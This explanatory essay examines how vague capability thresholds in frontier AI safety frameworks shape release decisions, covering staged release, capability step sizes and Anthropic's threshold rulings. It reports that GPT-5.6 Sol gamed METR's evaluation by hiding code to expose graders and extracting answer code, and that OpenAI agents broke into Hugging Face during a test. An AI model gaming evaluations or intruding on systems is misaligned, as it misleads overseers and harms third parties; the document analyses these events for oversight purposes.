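# Releasing AI models in small steps when capability thresholds are vague

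## What is a capability threshold, and in what ways is it vague?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the most dangerous things their models might become able to do. The core of a safety framework is a set of capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer says it must strengthen its safeguards or stop when a model reaches the threshold. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as filtering its answers, limiting who may use it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

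Developers wrote most of these frameworks after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had kept the promise and six that had not. Legislators have since begun to rely on the frameworks. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to a million dollars each time they violate it, though the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

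Developers release models in long series, each often only a little more capable than the one before. For each one, they have to decide whether it has reached a threshold, and usually neither the wording of the threshold nor the available tests make the answer clear.

### One model, from training to release

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three stages for a new model. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments without live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work, and after that outside customers get access. The model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

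OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out three areas for testing: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it to outsiders. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level.

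A developer can hardly test directly whether a model enables amateurs to make a pathogen, so it relies largely on rule-out tests. These are tasks so much easier than the real thing that any model that fails them must be below the threshold. For example, a model that cannot answer a virologist's questions about a failed experiment will not coach a beginner through a whole project. If a model passes, the developer loses a reason to believe it is safe, but the model may still be far from the ability the threshold describes. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a model it had not yet released is best read in this sense.

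The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, which recommends a level of safeguards. The company's leadership, overseen by a board committee, accepts or rejects the recommendation. If OpenAI releases the model, it also publishes a system card, which describes the tests, risks and safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer is an employee whose duties under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include making judgment calls about how to interpret the policy. So when a threshold is unclear, the people who decide what it means work for the company that built the model and wants to sell it.

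### How the thresholds read

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers known types of weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons of this kind that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". For models at this level, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers), access controls, an ongoing search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and security measures.

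The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic explains that such a model would let a well-resourced team carry a project from design to deployment when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of "a small number" of world-leading specialists. Footnotes narrow these terms, which the company last revised in May 2026. The harm is comparable to that of Covid-19 or worse. The team has, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and "a small number" means, for example, hundreds.

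That wording is much more definite than "dangerous", but it is still vague. Anthropic doesn't say how to measure help or how much counts as "significantly help". Help could mean a better chance of success, months saved, or getting a beginner past a step where most give up. Anthropic also gives no baseline for the lower threshold, since the footnote about 2023 belongs to the higher one. Going by the example given, "basic technical backgrounds" covers both a new microbiology graduate who has spent a summer working in a lab and a computer science graduate who has never held a pipette, and a model might help one of them much more than the other.

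Even the footnote on specialists, which seems the most precise of all, is vague, because "hundreds" could mean two hundred or nine hundred. The larger the pool, the less capable a model has to be to replace its weakest member. A model that could replace the nine-hundredth best specialist in the world but not the two-hundredth would cross the threshold if the pool were nine hundred people, but not if it were two hundred. Someone must also decide which specialists are "world-leading". Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

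OpenAI's nearest counterpart is its High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and the word "relevant" may exclude the computer scientist. Help with creating the threat is enough for OpenAI, whereas Anthropic also requires help with deploying it. OpenAI doesn't specify the scale of the threat, only that of the wider risk (terror attacks with known agents becoming more likely and more frequent). A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other, though they are similar enough that people tend to speak of them as one. OpenAI's text dates from April 2025,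 and the company has been rewriting it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework and judged the definitions in 3.0 less precise. For weapons of mass destruction, the company had earlier named "dual-use scientific protocols" and a self-replicating agent. Version 3.0 refers instead to "uplift in reference scenarios", where uplift is the extra success a user gets from the model. The threshold therefore depends on which scenarios the company picks and how much uplift it considers enough. The same revision removed the figures from the threshold for automated AI research. The company had illustrated "substantially accelerating" with "e.g. 2x", relative to the rates of 2020–2024, but it now uses "historical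 rates" for the comparison.

### Four problems under one name

The word "vagueness" covers at least four separate problems here, with different remedies. In a hypothetical perfect trial, ten thousand amateurs try to make a dangerous agent, half with the new model and half with whatever comparison the threshold names. The developer learns without error that the model raises the share who succeed from 5 to 7 per cent.

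*Borderline cases* remain even after such a trial. People who know the results can still reasonably be unsure whether two more successes in every hundred attempts amount to "significant" help. The same goes for "basic", "serious" and "a small number". Each term has clear cases on either side, but in between, its meaning doesn't settle whether it applies, or at least not in a way anyone can discover (philosophers disagree about which). More data will not resolve these cases. A developer can stipulate a figure instead, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits based partly on a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

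A threshold has *several readings* when its wording could mean any of a few fairly definite things and the author has not chosen one. For example, "help" could mean that more people finish or that they get further. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that it is not clear which capability OpenAI's High biological threshold is about. Similarly, one branch of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", but the company's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* explained this to the public as "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person at two steps out of fifty fails the stricter wording but meets the looser one. The post may only be loose popular phrasing, but an outsider cannot tell which version the company applied. An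 author can easily fix this kind of vagueness by choosing a reading and writing it down. Anthropic did so in July 2026, when it ruled that AI progress at a constant rate does not meet its threshold for automated research, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools.

The imagined trial removes uncertainty about *facts that the tests do not establish*. Even when the threshold is worded precisely, such as "raises the success rate by at least half", the developer may be unable to find out whether the model meets it. This is ignorance about the model, which better tests can fix.

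*The link between capability and harm* remains unknown even after a perfect trial. The developer knows that success rises from 5 to 7 per cent among people who try, but not how many people would try, how many of them would persist for months, or how often police would stop them first. It therefore cannot say how many deaths the increase would cause, or whether the threshold is set at the right level. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that states what probability of such harm it would accept, and none that publishes estimates of probability and severity for its own scenarios. Tests can narrow this gap slightly, for instance by including the purchase of materials, but examining a model cannot show how many would-be attackers there are or how skilled they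 are.

Better tests could therefore remove one of the four problems and reduce another. They cannot help with words that have borderline cases, or with thresholds that can be read in several ways when no one has chosen a reading, so it is a mistake to postpone decisions about those in the hope of clearer results.

### What a developer can learn from two measurements

Actual tests fall short of the perfect trial. The closest published test in biology is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but one had AI tools blocked, while the other had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI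 with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

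The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within the range of chance. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

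The upper end of that interval is the most useful part for a developer asking whether its model can "significantly help" amateurs. A fivefold or tenfold effect, which one might fear from the models' scores on written biology tests, looks very unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models. The lower end is below one, so the data also fit a slight hindrance. The interval covers nearly all the effects a developer would want to tell apart. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the actual rates were so much lower that the trial lost most of its statistical power. They calculated that a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks only 36 per cent of the time, so the finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

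Some of the remaining questions depend on how the threshold's terms are defined, not on sample size. AI probably helped if "help" means getting further through a task. Participants with AI tended to complete more of the steps in each task (the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task), and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Whether AI helped people finish depends on which tasks they have to finish. The group with AI did no better at completing all three core tasks, but its success rate was higher on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture (68.8 per cent against 55.3, a difference just short of statistical significance). The comparison group used an internet without AI, which roughly matches OpenAI's 2021 baseline but does not match Anthropic's baseline of a world with 2023 models. To run the trial, Hong and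 colleagues also had to replace "novice" with a figure, two weeks of experience, which neither company has adopted.

Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while the participants were still doing their lab work, and the paper appeared in February 2026. A developer deciding about a model later that year could use the paper's method and take its results as a starting estimate, but could not judge its own model from the paper alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, since newer tools and more practised users might achieve more. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

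The other measurement concerns AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and works out the task length, in human hours, at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. When METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated (METR, 2026). Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions to expose the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer.

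The result depends on how METR scores such episodes. Under its usual rule, which treats cheating as failure, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the episodes, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is so wide because hardly any data remain for the longest tasks. If METR counts them as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

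Repeating the same tasks would not narrow the spread in the numbers, which comes mainly from the scoring rule. Tasks that a model cannot cheat on would help, so part of the problem is missing evidence that better tests could supply. It is also undecided which ability the threshold refers to. A stolen answer doesn't show that Sol can do the work of a researcher, but stealing it is a small demonstration that Sol can break into computer systems.

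METR still judged that Sol does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That threshold requires fully automated AI research, meaning either an agent better than human research scientists or a whole generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR based its judgment on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The argument is reasonable, but it works because Sol is far from the threshold. For a model close to the threshold, three figures that differ by a factor of more than twenty would be little help in deciding whether the model had crossed it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this changed no conclusions, and advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as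 formal oversight.

### How much the frameworks commit anyone to

A clear threshold can still have a vague promise attached to it. If a company promises to "consider" a pause once a model reaches a certain level, people can know exactly what that level is and still not know what the company will do. Stelling and colleagues examined both the thresholds and the promises in their December 2025 assessment of the twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (fulfilled to the highest standard). Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones, and the weighted scores in four areas counted equally towards the total. One researcher scored each area first, and two others checked the results for consistency.

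The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on numerical thresholds, typically because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift would be meaningful. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most hedged their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that these texts make it hard to predict what a company will decide, and hard to establish afterwards whether it did what it promised.

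The scores deserve some caution because they measure what a policy says, not what the company does. A careless company with a detailed policy scores better than a careful one with a terse policy. The grading deliberately holds the policies to the standard of much older industries. It also involves judgment, and SaferAI, the graders' organisation, had helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The graders used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced with a very different one.

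An imaginary company that had adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which is perhaps the more telling figure. Much of the looseness is therefore a choice, since for many provisions some competitor has already written something firmer. The scope for borrowing varies by area. The imaginary company would score 75 per cent on governance, meaning who decides and who checks, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes the thresholds themselves. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for doing better on risk analysis and evaluation may not exist yet.

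## Why do developers release models in small steps, and are the steps small?

A developer that cannot say in advance how capable a model must be to be dangerous may still hope to find out gradually, by releasing models that are each slightly stronger than the last and watching what happens. OpenAI has defended its releases in roughly these terms for years. The strength of this defence depends largely on whether the steps are small.

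### The case for gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that developers learn more by running weaker systems in the real world than by planning "in a vacuum", because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) It also argued that gradual change gives the public and governments time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and pass regulations "while the stakes are relatively low", and avoids situations where there is only "one shot to get it right". With a much stronger model, the first mistake might be too big to recover from. If a model only slightly stronger than its predecessor turns out to be dangerous, the harm will probably be limited, and the developer can restrict the model and fix its safeguards before building the next one.

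*Planning for AGI and beyond*, as posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, also argues that reaching AGI sooner could mean reaching it in smaller steps. If AGI arrives late, developers may by then have a "compute overhang", a stock of spare computing power that lets someone jump to a much stronger model all at once. However, selling successful models also pays for more computers, which weakens the argument.

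OpenAI is confident in gradual release because it expects AI to develop through a continuous series of more and more useful systems, each of which helps to make the next one safe. The company explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly. If that were so, developers could learn little from today's systems about the dangerous one, and could only practise for it. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. In that case it might give the model only to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

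Even if progress is continuous, learning about a model takes time, and new models can arrive before a study of the old ones is finished, as happened to Hong and colleagues. A developer that releases its next model before it understands the last one gets little of the promised benefit of small steps.

The evidence on whether society adapts is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That is more than three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic first gave to selected partners to find and fix such flaws. The timing doesn't prove that the model found them, but such a rise in disclosures is what adaptation would look like. But in September 2026, OpenAI published an essay whose author feared that "no one is prepared" for continued rapid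 progress. The company had argued more than three years earlier that gradual releases would give people time to prepare.

Mistakes have also done little harm so far, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the steps were small. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that these limits had until then given it confidence that its models were safe to release, since they could not do severe harm even without safeguards. The company expected this to change soon, so the lack of serious harm from releases up to 2025 is weak evidence that later ones will be safe.

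Developers also have commercial reasons to release often. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* says that learning from deployed products "aligns well with their commercial strategy". New models attract customers, and a lead doesn't last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since early 2024 the most capable model has typically held its position for about seven weeks. A company that held back a finished model for six months could expect three or four other models to take the lead in the meantime.

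Competition explains only part of the pace, however. A later list from Epoch AI shows that the record was broken twelve times between September 2024 and June 2026, and in seven of those cases OpenAI broke its own record. None of this refutes the safety argument. But a company with products to sell would probably release often even if the argument were wrong, so frequent releases are not evidence for it.

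### GPT-2, the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI instead released a much smaller version as an experiment in responsible disclosure. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

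OpenAI adopted the plan it called "staged release" only in May, three months after the announcement. It published larger and larger versions, pausing between them to look for problems. The February version had 124 million parameters, or individual weights. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In its August *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or findings from its research partners, could still change its plan to release the full model.

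OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and nothing it learned along the way stopped it from releasing the full model. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes how partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's texts, which the company considered too few for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Other developers had by then released larger models, so holding GPT-2 back would have achieved little. OpenAI released the full model partly to give others a complete example of a staged release.

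Before the final release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts on a scale up to 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72. OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model, reasoning that foreshadows many later decisions. But the 355-million-parameter version, which the public had in May, scored 6.07. The full model's gain over that version was 0.84 points, more than four times the gain that OpenAI cited.

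OpenAI now describes its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power. Judging by those nine months, the critics were right that the alarm was premature. But the delay had few downsides, and in February 2019 nobody could have known how people would use the model. We can learn less from GPT-2 about whether staging prevents harm, because OpenAI found no serious harm at any stage.

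### When does staging help?

The meaning of "staged release" has changed since 2019, when it meant giving everyone a weaker version of a model first. Most leading models now run on their developers' computers, and customers reach them over the internet. Staged release today usually means giving a model, or its riskiest functions, to a few users first and to more later.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, doubted that staging a release usually does much good, because a new model is rarely much more capable than those already available. He also thought staging was unnecessary for a company that does everything else well. Such a company would bring out a model's dangerous abilities in testing, leave a safety buffer by acting before the model reaches the level it believes to be dangerous, make the model hard to manipulate, and monitor how people use it.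 But he thought no company was doing all of that very well.

He expected staging to matter more once "smallish advances" could enable catastrophic misuse. He wrote before there were warning signs of dangerous capabilities, and said his doubts applied only for the time being. He tentatively suggested that companies first release their strongest models without fine-tuning (further training by customers) or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Alternatively, they could give fuller access only to trusted users, or to a group small enough to monitor closely. At least in cybersecurity, the situation he described seemed to have arrived by August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model.

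One reader agreed that staging is unnecessary when a model can do little more than its predecessors, provided that wider testing would not reveal new weaknesses. But the reader said this argument overlooks developers who publish their models' weights. Staging requires these developers to wait before publishing, which the reader considered a crucial reason to demand staging for any model claimed to match the strongest ones.

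The reply is convincing, because a company can switch off a model on its own computers but cannot recall published weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The argument that small mistakes are easy to correct therefore fails for published weights, however small the step. Published weights also limit how long other companies' caution can help. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with public weights have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average. If the same lag holds for dangerous abilities, defenders who get a closed model first have about four months before others can download something similar.

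### How big are the steps?

Epoch AI combines the results of more than fifty tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, the record score rises from 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). If each new record counts as a step, there are 22 steps, which average 1.6 points. The largest, from o1-mini to o1 in late 2024, is 6.2 points.

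This count makes the steps look somewhat smaller than they were, because some of the record-setting models came out on the same day. Epoch counts 17 changes of leader, averaging about 2.1 points, with the largest being 6.6 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini. The typical step is small on either count.

The average step is also smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, which is about seven times as wide as an average step. Some of the record-setting models may have been no better than their predecessors, and others may have improved by much more than the table suggests.

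Progress can be fast even when each step is small. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such training improved by 6 points a year. A company could halve the size of its steps without slowing down by releasing twice as often, but it would then have half as long to learn from each model.

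Capability thresholds concern particular abilities, and a modest general improvement can bring a large change in one of them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, a seemingly moderate improvement on the 16 completed by Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. An attacker who wants control of a network gains little from a model that always stops halfway, so the completion rate probably matters more than the average number of steps.

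Epoch's table has no score for Mythos Preview, so it is hard to say how large a general step the model was. GPT-5.5 does have a score, only three points above that of Opus 4.6 on the index. Yet sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows that a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also reaches full takeover in its best attempts. A general improvement of about three points thus seems to have accompanied the change from never reaching full takeover to sometimes reaching it, although the variant may be better at hacking than the ordinary model.

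The test was easier than a real attack because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

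OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, two months apart in 2026. Their scores show how much the size of a step depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, lists the results of two security tests. The fourth test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games, all solvable by humans, that come without instructions. Astra's score on it comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Sol's from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

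| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ExploitGym (security) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench (security) | 78.5% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8% | 62.7% |

Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable. Models now score so high on ExploitBench that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, so Astra may be further ahead of Sol than the figures show. The ARC-AGI-3 games don't measure a dangerous ability, but a developer that had looked only at the computer-use scores would have had little warning of the eightfold rise in game scores, which ARC Prize calls a "step-function change".

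Even on one test, the size of the step depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The figures in the table come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. Many reports mistakenly compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that it did too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol also does better with such help. A developer that tests a model without the tools its users will have can therefore mistake a large step for a small one.

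### Steps inside the company

These figures describe models that their makers have announced. Inside a company the steps can be larger, because a company need not release every model it builds, and its employees use new models before customers do. For example, staff might start using a model six points ahead of anything on sale before the company releases weaker versions to the public two points at a time.

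A model can also improve without changing its name. A month after the first network test, the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in training). ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. It also solved the industrial simulation, which the earlier version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10 attempts.

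Several of the 2026 incidents happened before any customer was involved. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks in June, before OpenAI released it in July. Also in July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. A gradual release to customers starts too late to prevent accidents like these. Preventing them requires safeguards during training and testing, which OpenAI's framework requires only at the Critical level.

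## How did Anthropic decide as its models came close to its thresholds?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, in September 2023, so it has the longest record of such decisions. In early versions of its policy, the company promised to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model exceeded a certain capability. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023 and ASL-3 to the next level of risk. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about such models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

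### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

The first hard case was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then eight days old, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's evaluators had found that Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on whether someone could use the model to make something like Covid-19: "basically, our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

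Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on. It didn't claim that the model had crossed the threshold, and "might be possible" doesn't establish that it had. This is precautionary activation, in which a developer applies a threshold's safeguards without declaring that the model has crossed it. Anthropic had sketched these safeguards in October 2024: access controls, classifiers, a more thorough analysis of conversations afterwards, and a search for new jailbreaks.

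Precautionary activation is a good way to handle a borderline case when the safeguards are affordable, because the company doesn't have to settle what "significantly help" means before the release. The safeguards are already working if the model is above the threshold, and if it is below, the company has wasted some money and inconvenienced some biologists. Anthropic later wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost.

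Treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model still left Anthropic with the difficult question of whether it needed ASL-4, which the company announced it had ruled out. Obsolete pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that the policy in force contained no such definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was true, but the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the level, and the new policy didn't include these in any detail. Outsiders therefore had little way to check Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was below the next level.

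Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected when Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security requirements in May 2025. ASL-3 requires the company to protect a model's weights from theft, except by attackers listed in a footnote. The footnote had exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy extended the exemption to sophisticated insiders in general. Greenblatt argued that a safety policy cannot work if the company lowers a requirement just before it has to meet it. In the changelog on its website, Anthropic (2026) calls the revision "minor". Whether it was minor depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic doesn't say there. Greenblatt's point about timing holds either way, because a company has little reason to improve its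 security if it can relax the requirement in the week before a release.

### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the work of a junior researcher

Anthropic next had trouble with its threshold for AI research, which it had split into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document that would identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain what the company had done about them.

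Anthropic decided that neither Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, nor Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had crossed the threshold. Both times, it admitted that it was becoming hard to be confident of this and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Part of the reason was that Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

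Anthropic therefore based its ruling on Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which it reported in the model's system card. None of the 16 thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding and tools.

Asking employees had some merit, because they used the model for the work in question and could judge things that automated tests miss, such as whether it notices that a project has gone wrong. The three months in the question also added a small safety buffer, since the answer had to allow for improvements in the software around the model. But there were only 16 of them. Even if they had been a random sample of the staff, the result would be compatible with about one employee in six disagreeing (the upper limit of a 95 per cent interval is 17 per cent). They also worked for the company whose release depended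 on the answer. And "drop-in replacement" is a demanding standard. A model that does nine-tenths of a junior researcher's job and needs a colleague for the rest doesn't meet it, although a company with thousands of copies of that model might do far more research than before.

In addition to using the survey, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Such a report examines whether a model might secretly work against the people using it, and what would stop it. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. Anthropic had in effect repeated its 2025 approach to the weapons threshold, doing much of what crossing the research threshold would require without saying that the model had crossed it.

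This was a sensible solution, though the promise's trigger is also vague, because a model can exceed Opus 4.5 without "clearly" exceeding it. This vagueness does less harm than it might because Anthropic fixed the comparison at Opus 4.5, so a series of small improvements will eventually add up to a clear one.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks after publishing that report, Anthropic replaced its policy. In a post on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had achieved some of its aims. It had led the company to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that thresholds would create agreement about risk. It had planned to introduce safeguards itself when a model reached a threshold, and to use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act.

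Anthropic reported that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had crossed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

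When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it could switch on safeguards, but it could not easily use that doubt to persuade anyone else. Such doubt is a good enough reason for a company to spend its own money, but a weak argument for making its competitors do the same.
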